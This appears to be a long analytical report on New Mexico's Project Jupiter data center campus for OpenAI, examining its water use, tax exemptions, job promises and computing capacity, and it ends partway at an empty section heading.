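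The word "potable" may have been added innocently, to exempt construction and the first fill, which a cap on all water would have made difficult. In the fall of 2025, the developers told Commissioner Gloria Gameros that they were considering non-potable or brackish wells for both. But the contract doesn't limit the exemption to temporary uses. Haussamen doubted in a later column that the county could enforce the broader promise on the website. The county could sue, but a court would normally begin with the words of the agreement, and the website would be weaker evidence.

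### Water for the turbines

The exemption became a public issue on April 7, 2026. Nat Chakeres, general counsel at the Office of the State Engineer, which administers New Mexico's water rights, told the Santa Fe New Mexican that the two planned turbine plants needed nearly a million gallons a day. This was almost 50 times the average the developers had advertised. A spokeswoman for the office told Haussamen that Chakeres's figure came from conversations with Project Jupiter's representatives.

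Oracle neither confirmed nor denied the amount, but confirmed that it would use non-potable water for construction and for cooling at the data center and the microgrids. The developers' earlier list had not included the microgrids. Manuel Sanchez, the commission's chair and a supporter of the project, complained of "a moving target" and said BorderPlex wasn't keeping commissioners informed.

The estimate is plausible for the turbines. At 2.21 gigawatts around the clock, a million gallons a day works out to about 19 gallons per megawatt-hour. A gas plant that also runs a steam turbine and cools it by evaporation commonly uses around 200. The developers had apparently avoided that kind of cooling, but the plants were so large that even a modest rate of use meant a large total.

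On April 14, a week after the story appeared, commissioners voted to investigate the water plans and negotiate with the companies. Oracle announced the change to fuel cells 13 days later. The water dispute may have made that change more attractive, but the companies had probably begun planning it earlier, since a power plant of that size takes more than two weeks to design.

### Do fuel cells need almost no water?

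Oracle says the fuel cells would need a negligible amount of water, and the chemistry supports the claim. The cells use steam to break down natural gas, but they produce three molecules of water for each one they use. Once a cell is running, it can recycle some of its exhaust steam and needs no outside supply. At full output, the plant would release more than 4 million gallons of water a day into the air as vapor, all of it formed when the gas reacts with oxygen.

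Starting a cold cell takes outside water. If each of the 7,500 Energy Servers needed 300 gallons, the plant would need about 7 acre-feet for each full startup. Workers would also use some water for cleaning and maintenance. These amounts are far smaller than the turbines' 1,100 acre-feet a year.

The reasons for doubt have more to do with the developers' record and the contracts. The developers gave the state a much higher figure for the turbines than they gave residents, and the county's cap would still allow large non-potable uses. Chakeres told Bowling in September, months after the switch, that the developers intended to buy existing water rights for long-term use. Those rights might cover only the first fill and a reserve, but developers who needed almost no water would have little reason to buy many, so the amount they buy will be useful evidence.

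Some publicly cited water-use figures also appear to be left over from the turbine plan. In August 2026, *Stansbury demands answers on Project Jupiter's water use* (Hendricks, 2026) attributed a figure of nearly a million gallons a day to Rep. Melanie Stansbury's office, though the office itself wrote of more than a million. Neither account explains why fuel cells would need that much. Stansbury acknowledged on a press call that her office had no confirmed figures, and she asked state agencies for separate totals for construction and operation.

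The fuel cells themselves probably use negligible water, as claimed. A binding limit on water from every source would give the county the promise that commissioners thought they already had, and it would barely constrain Oracle if the company's figures are right.

### The sod farm's well

Most of the water for construction comes from Santa Teresa Capital, whose wells near the site irrigate a commercial sod farm. Jennifer Bradfute, then a BorderPlex consultant, told the county planning commission in October 2025 that the developers were buying the farm's excess water and bringing it to the site through a temporary line. Haussamen later watched trucks spray the ground at the western power plant site, where crews were moving earth.

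On October 21, 2025, Santa Teresa Capital applied to replace a failed well. The company told the state that two other wells had also failed and that the remaining two couldn't supply both the sod farm and a "large-scale industrial project". It warned of serious economic losses for both. The State Engineer's office approved the well as an emergency two days later.

The application concerned an existing right to 2,400 acre-feet a year, with a priority date of 1971, rather than a new allocation. The company asked the state to let it pump that water from a new place within 100 feet of the old well. The amount also covers the sod farm, so the 2,400 acre-feet that Bowling says Project Jupiter's developers can use from the well is the most they could buy if the farm took none.

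The new well pumped more than 103 million gallons between April 2026, when public meter readings began, and August 20, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Supreme Court Asked to Stop Illegal Water Use* (2026). The center opposes the project but took the number from the state's meter data. The total may include irrigation water, since the company had asked for the well to serve both customers. It is therefore an upper bound on the construction water from this well, but the site could also have received water from the company's other wells.

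### The fight over the emergency approval

The Office of the State Engineer received 32 letters of protest. The Center for Biological Diversity filed its protest on January 9, 2026, and asked for a hearing. By early September the case was on the hearing unit's docket but had no date, and the well was still pumping. Chakeres said the lack of a date was normal with so many protests, since staff had to confirm everyone's contact details.

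The center took the matter to the New Mexico Supreme Court on August 20. Center for Biological Diversity's *Emergency Verified Petition for Writ of Mandamus and Request for Stay* (2026) argues that the state had approved a change of use, from irrigation to construction, without the notice and hearing that state law requires. The emergency law lets an owner drill a replacement within 100 feet before a hearing if four conditions hold:

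1. The new well draws on the same underground source.
2. The owner takes no more water than the right allowed at the original well.
3. Waiting for a hearing would cause crop loss or other serious economic loss.
4. The owner notifies the state before drilling and applies for a permit within 30 days after drilling begins.

The center mainly disputes the third condition. It argues that lawmakers wrote the exception to help farmers whose wells fail in the growing season, not to help an owner serve a new customer. It accepts that the exception could have covered a replacement well that served only the sod farm.

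The state has a reasonable answer. According to the company's letter, the right was already permitted for industrial and commercial use as well as irrigation. State Engineer Elizabeth Anderson wrote to Stansbury that the owner had for years supplied construction projects as well as the farm. If so, selling water to Project Jupiter is less of a change than the center suggests. But in an earlier interview with NPR, reported in *Worries over water* (Burnett, 2026), Anderson weakened that defense by describing the arrangement as taking an existing right and "using it for something else". The case depends largely on whether the legal test is the uses listed in a permit or how the owner has actually used the water.

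The justices unanimously suspended the authorization on August 23. Their *Order requesting response and granting stay* (New Mexico Supreme Court, 2026) covered only the use of the new well for Project Jupiter's construction. It didn't stop construction or suspend the project's other water approvals (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*). Attorney General Raúl Torrez then supported the petition, arguing that state agencies had cut corners for the project (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico DOJ files support for Project Jupiter permit petitions*).

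The court rejected the challenge on September 17. *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center* (Kinsey, 2026) reported that the ruling restored the site's access to groundwater. The protests still await their administrative hearing. On November 19, the Center for Biological Diversity filed a new suit against the State Engineer's office in a lower court in Santa Fe County, asking for a pause in construction water use until the state meets the notice and hearing requirements (*Lawsuit Challenges New Mexico’s OK of Water for Project Jupiter Construction*, 2026). As of early December, there were no news reports of a ruling.

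### How the amounts compare with farming and local supply

The wells draw on the Lower Rio Grande basin, where New Mexico must cut groundwater pumping by 18,200 acre-feet a year by 2036 under a settlement with Texas, Colorado and the federal government. The US Supreme Court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to the Office of the Governor of New Mexico's *U.S. Supreme Court approves Rio Grande Compact settlement agreement* (2026). Burnett reports that the state will retire 9,200 acres of irrigated farmland to make the cut. That is about 2 acre-feet a year for each acre, which gives a rough way to convert the campus's water use into an equivalent area of farmland.

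| Amount of water | Acre-feet a year | Compared with the required cut | Equivalent farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| County's cap on potable water | 22 | 0.1 percent | 11 acres |
| New well at its April–August 2026 pace | 800 to 1,000 | 4 to 6 percent | 400 to 500 acres |
| Turbine plan | About 1,100 | 6 percent | 550 acres |
| Sod farm's wells, average of the latest five years | 1,222 | 7 percent | 610 acres |
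| Sod farm's full right | 2,400 | 13 percent | 1,200 acres |

Stansbury calculated that the full water right could grow 2,000 to 3,000 acres of green chiles. Each acre would get only about a foot of water a year, so the estimate looks high.

Even the turbines' demand would have been small for the county as a whole. A reader commenting on Haussamen's column put a million gallons a day at a quarter of 1 percent of the county's water. That implies the county's total is about 450,000 acre-feet a year, which is plausible given how much irrigated farming it has. But the basin is already short of water. Elephant Butte Reservoir is at its lowest level since 1971, and Eusebio Ingol Blanco, a water engineer at New Mexico State University, told Burnett that groundwater levels were falling by more than one or two feet a year. Even a small new use makes the required cut harder if it adds to pumping.

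Oracle says its water purchase from the sod farm doesn't add to pumping. In April it described the purchase as "reallocating existing water usage" and said the farm's total would still be below its historical level. Whether that is true depends on the year chosen for comparison. According to the center's protest, which uses state meter data, the farm averaged 1,528 acre-feet a year over about a decade. Its use peaked at 2,089 acre-feet in 2019 and fell to 553 in 2024. If pumping rose to 2,000 acre-feet, it would be below the historical peak but 64 percent above the recent average.

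A gallon sold to the site may take more from the aquifer than a gallon spread on grass, because some irrigation water seeps back into the ground, while water sprayed to control dust mostly evaporates. Farmers also irrigate sod for only about seven months a year, whereas construction continues all year.

In a severe shortage, the state could also cut off the farm's 1971 water right if it strictly enforced New Mexico law, which gives priority to older rights. Farmers in the Elephant Butte Irrigation District have rights dating from 1903. A cutoff would affect construction and any later use of the farm's right, but the finished offices would get their drinking water from the utility.

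Not all farmers oppose the project. Edward Ogaz, who grows 500 acres of chiles and leads the New Mexico Chile Association, told Burnett that everyone "has a straw" in the basin. He believed the developers' promise to stay within the sod farm's allotment and expected no lasting effect on other growers. State Rep. Micaela Lara Cadena objects to paying farmers to retire land while the state lets a new industry use the same groundwater. If the campus needs only 22 acre-feet a year after construction, her objection applies mainly to the next few years.

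### Arsenic, salt and the $50 million

Arsenic dissolves into the area's groundwater from minerals in rock and sediment. It has no taste at the levels found in most drinking water, but drinking it for years raises the risk of several cancers. The federal limit is 10 parts per billion. Utilities usually remove arsenic with filters, and they must regularly test the water and replace the filter material.

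The Camino Real Regional Utility Authority serves Santa Teresa and Sunland Park through about 8,000 accounts. Maldonado's slides list arsenic violations and decaying equipment among the utility's problems, and report that some families spend hundreds of dollars a month on bottled water. The campus's 22 acre-feet of drinking water would be about as much as 45 to 65 homes use, or less than 1 percent of the utility's accounts. The extra demand is therefore minor compared with the utility's difficulty in treating the water it already supplies.

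Much of the local groundwater is also brackish, meaning saltier than fresh water but less salty than the sea. The county plans a desalination plant to make such water drinkable. Maldonado argues that desalination is too expensive, at $357 to $782 per acre-foot, and leaves salty waste that can contaminate soil and groundwater. The waste is a serious concern, but the cost is a weak objection for a company of Oracle's size. At the higher price, treating even the turbines' 1,100 acre-feet would have cost less than $900,000 a year.

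Oracle has promised $50 million to help the county build and repair its water systems. Pitcock said the money would help address problems including arsenic, salinity and agricultural pollution. If all of it went to Camino Real, it would come to about $6,250 per account, enough to substantially improve treatment plants and pipes. Burnett describes the money as an upgrade for the local utility, but Pitcock's wording would also allow the county to spend it elsewhere. Pitcock did not list specific projects or give a timetable.

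The money alone also can't guarantee safe water. A new arsenic plant needs trained staff and fresh filter material every year, and customers would normally pay for those through their bills. Better pipes wouldn't offset pumping from the sod farm's wells, because repairing the drinking-water system doesn't add water to the aquifer.

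## What would the county and the state gain?

The companies behind Project Jupiter have agreed to pay Doña Ana County and its schools $360 million over 30 years instead of property tax. The full tax would probably have been $5 billion to $11 billion. The state and county also expect about $600 million in tax on construction, but the amount depends on how much the companies build. In the contracts, the companies promise 750 full-time permanent jobs, and Oracle has since advertised up to 1,500. The companies had not reported any of these jobs by the end of June 2026.

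### The promised payments

| Promise | Amount | Schedule | Contract or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in lieu of property tax | $360 million | $12 million a year for 30 years | Contract |
| Gross receipts tax on construction | About $626 million after refunds | About three years | Forecast |
| Gross receipts tax once the campus is running | $680 million | $40 million a year for 17 years | Forecast |
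| Community grants | $6.9 million | One-time gifts | Contract |
| Water systems | $50 million | 80 percent paid by July 2026 | Contract |

A payment in lieu of taxes is an agreed sum that a company exempt from property tax pays a local government instead. Haussamen's *Project Jupiter's big promises are legally binding* (2025) gives the yearly split of these payments under the leases that commissioners approved. The county gets $10.8 million, the Gadsden school district about $820,000, and the Las Cruces and Hatch Valley districts about $386,000 between them.

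Schools therefore get a tenth of the money. Gadsden's schools receive 46 percent of the ordinary tax on the empty land, according to an estimate in the New Mexico Legislature's slides. The state pays most of the running costs of New Mexico's schools, so the schools mainly lose money for buildings and debt.

The developers had earlier offered $300 million, according to Accounting Today. The $12 million annual payment doesn't rise with prices, so at 2.5 percent inflation the last payment would buy about half as much as the first. The 30 payments together are worth about $184 million today at the 5 percent discount rate that state economists used in their study of the project.

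The slides estimate that $17 billion of construction would bring in $1.1 billion in gross receipts tax, at rates of 4.875 percent for the state and 1.6225 percent for the county. The companies would get $478 million of that back under the tax-sharing ordinance that commissioners passed with the bonds, leaving $414 million for the state and $212 million for the county. The $50 million for water systems comes out of the companies' refund, so it is tax they would have owed anyway.

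Pitcock attributed his figure of "over $600 million" to a study by the state's economic development department. But the department's September 2025 study forecast about $422 million in gross receipts tax over ten years, so his number matches the slides better.

The $6.9 million in grants includes $4 million for job training and a public safety building, $1.5 million for a Boys and Girls Club in Las Cruces, and $1 million for wildlife habitat. The other $400,000 is for studying a desalination plant and for buses between Las Cruces and Santa Teresa. Oracle had paid the Boys and Girls Club by July 2026.

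That month, Oracle's *Project Jupiter Will Bring More Than $4.7 Billion to New Mexico* (2026) added up the project's expected benefits. About $3.1 billion of the total is forecast economic activity, most of which is not government revenue. The 30 years of payments and the community grants make up less than 8 percent of the $4.7 billion. Oracle said its forecasts assume that the state approves the air permit and regulators approve the pipeline.

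The same release put the tax revenue already delivered at nearly $80 million. That appears to be $40 million of the water money plus $39.9 million in gross receipts tax from January to May. The state's share of the tax was three times the county's, which matches the ratio of their full tax rates, so Oracle was probably counting tax before any refund. If so, the $80 million may count some money twice. By September, Oracle (2026) had raised the total to nearly $100 million.

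### The property tax given up

The exemption's value depends on what the campus is worth, how New Mexico taxes property and what the local rate is. The legislature's slides contain enough for a rough estimate:

1. The real estate is worth $21 billion, and the companies would buy $144 billion of equipment over the life of the bonds.
2. New Mexico taxes one third of a property's value.
3. The slides put the current tax on 1,200 acres, at $4,025 an acre, at $55,427 a year. That works out to about $34.40 for every $1,000 of taxable value.
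4. One third of $21 billion is $7 billion, so the tax on the real estate would be about $241 million a year.
5. The equipment would never all be there at once. If the companies bought it evenly over 30 years and each machine lost its value over five, the machines on site would be worth about $12 billion at any time. The tax on them would be about $138 million a year.

The total is about $379 million a year, or $11.4 billion over 30 years. One year of full tax would be more than all 30 years of payments combined.

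The slides support the real estate figure. They describe the $12 million as what remains after a 95 percent cut in the real estate tax, which implies a full tax of $240 million. The equipment is fully exempt.

The estimate could still be too high. An assessor might value specialized buildings at less than they cost. The local tax rate could also fall, because part of it repays school and county bonds, and the campus would spread that debt over much more property. The campus would add about $11 billion of taxable value, probably more than all the property the county now taxes. But even if the real estate were assessed at half its stated value, the tax rate were halved and equipment were not taxed, the bill would be $60 million a year, five times the agreed payment.

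The New Mexico Economic Development Department's *Fiscal Impact Analysis and Economic Impact of the Expansion of Project Jupiter* (2025) gives a lower figure. Its last page values the property tax exemption at $1.85 billion over ten years, against $98.9 million in payments. At that rate, the exemption would be worth about $5.6 billion over 30 years.

The bonds also exempt equipment from gross receipts tax, as eCode360's *The County Industrial Revenue Bond Act* explains. This exemption has received much less attention than the property tax exemption, but the department valued it at three times as much, $5.56 billion over ten years. Without the exemption, about $4.2 billion would have gone to the state and $1.4 billion to the county. At the tax rates in force, those sums imply $85.5 billion of equipment in the first decade.

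### Would the companies have come without the exemption?

The developers argue that without the tax breaks there would be no campus to tax. Industrial revenue bonds work "by lowering certain taxes so that a project can grow", according to STACK Infrastructure's *Project Jupiter Partnership* (2025), the developers' leaflet for residents. On the same reasoning, the legislature's slides compare $985 million in payments and construction tax with the $1.7 million that the empty land would yield over 30 years.

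That comparison is fair only if the companies would certainly have gone elsewhere without the incentives. If they had built at Santa Teresa anyway and paid every tax in full, governments would have collected between $6.7 billion and $18 billion on the estimates above, depending on whose property tax figure is right and whether the tax on equipment counts. The incentives were worth offering if the chance of that happening was below about 15 percent on the low figure, or about 5 percent on the high one.

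The chance may well have been that small. Most states give data centers tax breaks, and Stargate's partners had hundreds of proposals to choose from. The more realistic alternative was a smaller discount. Each additional 5 percent of the real estate tax would have brought in $12 million a year, so a discount of 80 percent would have left $48 million a year in tax instead of $12 million.

On December 1, 2026, Oracle presented county commissioners with a new community benefits agreement (Salas, 2026, *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement*). The company would add $592 million in benefits if the county changed the existing terms to let the campus connect to El Paso Electric (Willis, 2026, *Oracle offers $592 million in new benefits as Project Jupiter seeks power*). Commissioners had questions about electricity costs, water rights, legal safeguards and the public's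 part in the decision. As of December 5, there were no reports that they had accepted the offer.

The $592 million offer is more than one and a half times the original payments and grants combined. The county may not have been able to get this money in 2025, because Oracle would be buying something new and now has a half-built campus that needs power. Spread over 30 years, the offer would come to about $20 million a year. Together with the existing payments, that is less than a tenth of the estimated full property tax.

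Meta's data center at Los Lunas is the best local evidence that a campus with tax breaks can still help public finances. Since construction began in 2015, the village's annual gross receipts tax revenue has risen from $11 million to $40 million, according to the slides, and the state and village have together received more than $300 million. Inflation and 20 percent population growth account for part of the increase, though the data center may have attracted some of the new residents.

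### The two economic studies

The state economic development department finished its study on September 12, 2025, a week before commissioners voted. The company supplied the estimates of jobs and spending. The department's economists said they made reasonable efforts to check that these were realistic. They then applied multipliers from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. A multiplier estimates how much further spending or hiring follows from each dollar or job.

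Project Jupiter is forecast to generate $96.8 billion of economic impact over ten years and a net gain of $641 million for public bodies, with $308 million going to the state and $333 million to the county. The $96.8 billion is a poor guide to local benefit because it probably consists largely of spending on computers made elsewhere.

The economists calculated a public return of 1,980 percent by subtracting $30.8 million of incentives from the gain and dividing the result by that $30.8 million. They left out the $7.4 billion of exemptions listed on the last page of their analysis. With those included, governments would collect about 9 cents for every dollar of tax they waived. The economists also included no aid under the Local Economic Development Act, although commissioners approved the gross receipts tax refund a week later.

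The state would receive 89 percent of its gain in the first four years and net less than $6 million a year after that. Oracle's July forecast for the operating years is over five times as high, at more than $30 million a year. The company attributed its forecast to an unnamed outside consultant and a model called IMPLAN, which also uses multipliers, but did not explain what would generate the extra tax. The forecasts for the county are much closer. State economists expect it to receive $24.5 million a year and Oracle expects about $22 million, both including the $12 million payment.

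The department's cost estimate looks too low. Its economists expected the project to bring only 38 new residents to New Mexico, so they put the added cost of public services at about $900,000 over ten years for the state and county together. They also assumed that all the workers would live in the area, but many could live across the state line in El Paso and spend most of their wages there. The itemized benefits to the county add up to $43 million more than the economists' headline total.

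The other study, *Economic Impact of Project Jupiter on New Mexico, 2026-2029*, came from New Mexico State University's Arrowhead Center, which published the results in a separate flyer. It covers construction from 2026 to 2028 and operations from 2027, which reach full scale in 2028. The university's economists took their projections from the developers' bond application, so the study is not an independent check on the developers' job or spending figures. The university had also signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developers. The study covers at most about two years of full operation, too short a period to show whether the gains last.

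Neither study was designed to estimate the cost of air pollution, greenhouse gases or groundwater use, or what the county might have gained from a different project or a tougher deal.

Forecasts of jobs outside the campus also vary widely. State economists expected 895, or about 1.2 for each permanent job on site. STACK Infrastructure's *Project Jupiter Economic Impact* (2025) cites a ratio of more than six. Haussamen's *County releases Project Jupiter job, economic details* (2025) estimated nearly 5,000 jobs, using multipliers from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group. STACK's ratio covers the whole US data center industry, including suppliers in other states, so the state's figure is a better guide for New Mexico.

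### What the companies promised on jobs

In their bond application, the developers forecast 2,500 construction jobs and 800 permanent ones. The data centers would employ 700 people at average salaries of $75,000 to $110,000, and the power plant another 100 at $125,000. The contracts give the same total, split into 750 full-time and 50 part-time jobs.

Oracle raised these forecasts to about 4,000 and up to 1,500 in January 2026. A spokesperson told the Albuquerque Journal that AI data centers need "a much larger team" to run their electrical, mechanical, server and network equipment, as well as security and supply staff. That is plausible for a campus of this size, but the developers already knew they were building for AI when they forecast 750.

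Two months later, Oracle told a court that the campus would have "at least 800" direct operational jobs. Bowling (2026), in *Court filing appears to contradict Project Jupiter's promised job figures*, treated this as an apparent cut of nearly half. Both statements can be true, since 800 is a minimum and 1,500 is a maximum that includes jobs elsewhere in the county. In July Oracle described the 1,500 even more loosely, as "ongoing project-supported jobs". State economists had already forecast 1,645 jobs on and off the campus, so Oracle could reach 1,500 without adding any jobs to the original 750.

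Oracle also raised its forecast of construction jobs again in July, to more than 7,000. Crews come and go on a large site, so this probably includes everyone who works there at some point, rather than 7,000 people at once.

The leases that commissioners approved contain only the original numbers. In them, the companies state that they intend to hire 750 full-time and 50 part-time workers within three years of opening. Salaries "shall" be between $75,000 and $100,000, and the companies must offer health insurance and pay at least half of the premiums. The leases include the 2,500 construction jobs as a projection.

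The penalty for missing the hiring target may be weak. A reader commenting on Haussamen's *County releases proposed Project Jupiter agreements* (2025) quoted a clause from a draft lease that would let the county raise the yearly payment if the company had fewer than 45 workers at the end of 2029, or fewer than 75 at the end of 2030 or 2031. The figures were in brackets, so they were not final. Even if a limit of 75 applied separately under each of the project's three leases, the total would be 225, less than a third of the promised jobs. The agreement on the gross receipts tax refund mentions 700 jobs. Another commenter found penalties in it for failing to report on employment and for spending too little on the project, but none for failing to hire.

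### Who has been hired so far

The first annual jobs report to the county, released in August 2026, listed no permanent jobs, which is normal for a campus that hasn't opened. It listed 2,105 construction jobs as of June 30, up from the 1,250 people on site in March. In all, 5,969 people had worked on the construction.

The report did not show how many of them were local, although the bond agreements require the companies to give county residents priority. According to Searchlight New Mexico's *New Project Jupiter report doesn't say if company hiring Doña Ana County*, Commissioner Susie Kimble believed Oracle had the information and was withholding it. State Rep. Micaela Lara Cadena called the report "eight pages of propaganda". State Rep. Sarah Silva, who had negotiated and campaigned for the project, had turned against it by then and accused Oracle of dishonesty.

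Oracle's own published count of New Mexicans rose from nearly 700 in July to nearly 1,000 in early September and 1,230 in October. The October figure includes 630 people from Doña Ana County, according to *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses* (Lopez, 2026).

Of everyone who has worked on the site, at most about a fifth were New Mexicans and a tenth were from the county. The New Mexican share rises to a third if July's 700 New Mexicans are compared with the 2,105 jobs on site in June. But Oracle described the October figure as the number of New Mexicans the project "has employed", which suggests a running total, so the comparison with everyone who has worked there is fairer.

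Lopez also reports that Oracle had awarded $994 million in contracts to 30 New Mexico firms by September 30 and had paid more than $160 million of it. The contracts equal about 6 percent of the $17 billion construction estimate. Some of that money will leave the state, since local firms may buy materials or hire workers from Texas.

The first public money for permanent staff came in May 2026, when a state board approved $3,056,745 for STACK to train 95 people. The award was the largest that quarter and about 25% of the total, according to Economic Development New Mexico's *$12 million approved to support more than 440 jobs this quarter* (2026). The average wage is $48 an hour, or about $100,000 a year for full-time work, which is at the top of the range in the leases.

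The state's job training program reimburses companies for part of a trainee's wages for up to six months. Companies get the money only after the training is complete, according to the New Mexico Economic Development Department's *State Job Training awards to boost skills of 225 New Mexicans* (2025). STACK's award covers 95 positions, about an eighth of the 750 full-time jobs. It comes to about $32,000 per person, or nearly two thirds of six months' pay. The trainees must have lived in New Mexico for at least a year.

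## How much computing would OpenAI get, and when?

OpenAI would probably get 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts of computers at Santa Teresa, or roughly 530,000 to 670,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. None were running by early December 2026. The companies plan to open the first building in the first half of 2027 and the whole campus by the end of 2028. Both dates look too early, because crews cannot build the campus's power plant until the state issues an air permit for it.

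### Why the capacity figures differ

The highest figure, 2.45 gigawatts, is the capacity of the fuel cells that Oracle plans to install. It measures electricity at the power plant, so Wheatley was wrong to call it "computing power".

The 2.2-gigawatt figure comes from *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on April 17 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers. The figure covers all the power the campus could draw, including power for cooling and lighting. Ten days later, Oracle switched from gas turbines to fuel cells. The turbines totaled 2,210 megawatts, so Epoch AI probably based its estimate on them. If so, the gap between 2.2 and 2.45 gigawatts comes from the change of power plant, not from electricity lost on the way to the chips.

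In July, Epoch AI published a new estimate in *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026), which projects 1,750 megawatts of IT power, the power that reaches the servers and their network and storage equipment. Epoch AI often checks such estimates by measuring chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The cooling plants at Santa Teresa were unfinished, and the estimate seems to be based on the fuel cells instead, since 1,750 megawatts is exactly their 2,450 megawatts divided by 1.4. The same ratio fits SoftBank's campus in Milam County, Texas, where Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) lists 857 megawatts of IT power and the April survey gives a total of 1.2 gigawatts.

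The 1,750-megawatt estimate is probably too high, because dividing the plant's full 2,450 megawatts by 1.4 leaves no fuel cells in reserve. Oracle has said the plant has substantial spare capacity, and in October it proposed a limit that works out to about 1,600 megawatts, with no loss of planned computing.

If the campus drew a steady 1.6 gigawatts, about 1.1 gigawatts would reach the computers. But the October limit is probably yearly, so demand could go higher on hot afternoons. If the campus averaged 80 percent of its peak demand, it could draw 2 gigawatts at the peak, with 1.4 to 1.5 gigawatts going to the computers.

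Figures for another Oracle campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, lead to a similar estimate. Its gas engines will total 2,582 megawatts, and its developer puts the IT power at 1.4 gigawatts. At the same ratio, Santa Teresa would have about 1.3 gigawatts of IT power.

With a peak draw of 2 gigawatts, the plant's capacity would divide roughly like this:

- About 0.45 gigawatts of fuel cells would stand in reserve.
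- Cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment would take nearly 0.6 gigawatts.
- The computers would get the remaining 1.4 gigawatts. If they used Blackwell chips, the chips themselves would take about 0.8 gigawatts, and the other processors, memory, storage and network equipment would take the rest.

So only about a third of the installed capacity would reach the AI chips. The proportion is similar at other large data centers that have their own power plants and cool their computers without evaporating water.

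### How many chips two gigawatts can run

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good basis for an estimate because Oracle also equips it for OpenAI and it also uses closed-loop cooling in a hot climate. Its developer, Crusoe, disclosed that each of the eight buildings would hold 50,000 Blackwell chips. The campus is designed to draw 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling.

1. Eight buildings with 50,000 chips each hold 400,000 chips.
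2. Dividing 1.2 billion watts by 400,000 gives 3,000 watts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment.
3. Dividing 2 billion watts by 3,000 gives about 670,000 chips.

Oracle's reported order for Abilene supports the first step. Tom's Hardware (*Oracle has reportedly placed an order for $40 billion in Nvidia AI*) put the order at about 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 chips.

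Oracle doesn't name the chips in its announcements about Santa Teresa. Epoch AI expects the Stargate sites to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips and later its next generation, Rubin. Rubin seems more likely for most of this campus, since Blackwell chips will be several years old by 2028. Newer chips tend to draw more power, so the campus would have fewer of them. If each chip needed 4,500 watts in all, 2 gigawatts would power about 440,000 chips.

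The number of chips is a poor measure of the computing OpenAI would get, because some chips are faster than others. Epoch AI converts different chips into equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip, based on how many 8-bit calculations they can do per second. Each Blackwell chip at Abilene counts as about 2.5 H100s. For New Mexico, Epoch AI assumes newer chips that do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Abilene's.

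| Power the campus draws | Blackwell chips it could run | Computing with Blackwell, in H100 equivalents | Computing with newer chips, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 gigawatts | 530,000 | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| 2 gigawatts | 670,000 | 1.7 million | 4.2 million |
| 2.45 gigawatts | 820,000 | 2.0 million | 5.1 million |

The last row is for a campus using every fuel cell, and it matches Epoch AI's projection of 5.1 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2028. By Epoch AI's count, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 added up to about 20 million H100 equivalents. The 3.3 to 4.2 million in the other two rows would be about a fifth of that, but the campus's share will be smaller in 2028 because the world total will have grown much larger.

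Epoch AI estimates the cost of building and equipping the campus at $66.3 billion, about 40 percent of the $165 billion bond ceiling. The ceiling also covers replacing the computers later.

### Jupiter's share of Stargate

Stargate had seven US sites under development in April 2026, with more than 9 gigawatts planned and 0.6 gigawatts running, all of it at Abilene. Oracle owns or will own the chips at five sites, and SoftBank will own them at the other two. All seven will serve OpenAI.

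| Site | Planned total power | Chip owner | Reported progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Oracle | Buildings under construction in October, power plant not begun |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Oracle | Construction well advanced in October, permit for the full power plant in November |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Oracle | Foundations in March |
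| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Oracle | Foundations in February |
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Oracle | Half running in April, the rest due by the end of September |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SoftBank | First building partly roofed in March, no computers running in July |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | SoftBank | Some land cleared in February |

On these figures, Project Jupiter is the largest of the seven sites, with a little under a quarter of the total planned power and 27 percent of Oracle's part. If it draws only 1.6 gigawatts, it falls behind the Shackelford County site and has about 18 percent of the total.

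The sites had changed since the September 2025 announcement. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts and moved the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Oracle's unnamed Midwest site had become two sites, in Wisconsin and Michigan. The Lordstown site turned out to be mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment, and the town has since banned future data centers.

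In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Adding that campus to the seven would bring the planned total to nearly 20 gigawatts and cut Jupiter's share to about 11 percent. But a campus of that size may take many years to build, so Santa Teresa, where thousands of people are already at work, still matters more to how much computing OpenAI has in 2028.

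### What has been built

Contractors Clayco and Kiewit filed their plans for the site with the US Environmental Protection Agency on September 18, 2025, the day before commissioners approved the bonds. According to El Chuqueño, they gave a construction period of October 1, 2025 to December 31, 2027 in their stormwater notice and said the work would disturb 600 acres.

Crews began clearing land that autumn. Satellite images from February 6, 2026 showed them starting foundations for two of the four main buildings and work on the cooling plants. In April the site had foundations but still no standing structures, according to Cleanview. By late June, Epoch AI saw structural work on the main buildings, but no finished roofs and no sign of cooling equipment running.

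Work sped up over the summer. At the end of July, Pitcock reported more than 2,700 construction workers, over 600 of whom had joined that month. They had logged more than 2 million hours in total. By October there were about 4,400 workers. At 45 hours a week each, they would log another 2 million hours in about ten weeks.

Oracle took local reporters around the site on October 13. They entered a building under construction and saw one of the cooling centers from a distance (Casillas, 2026, *ABC-7 gets behind-the-scenes look at Project Jupiter data center construction site*). The tour also stopped at the area set aside for the fuel cells. *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reports that construction there had not begun because the developers were waiting for the air permit.

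### How the pace compares with Abilene

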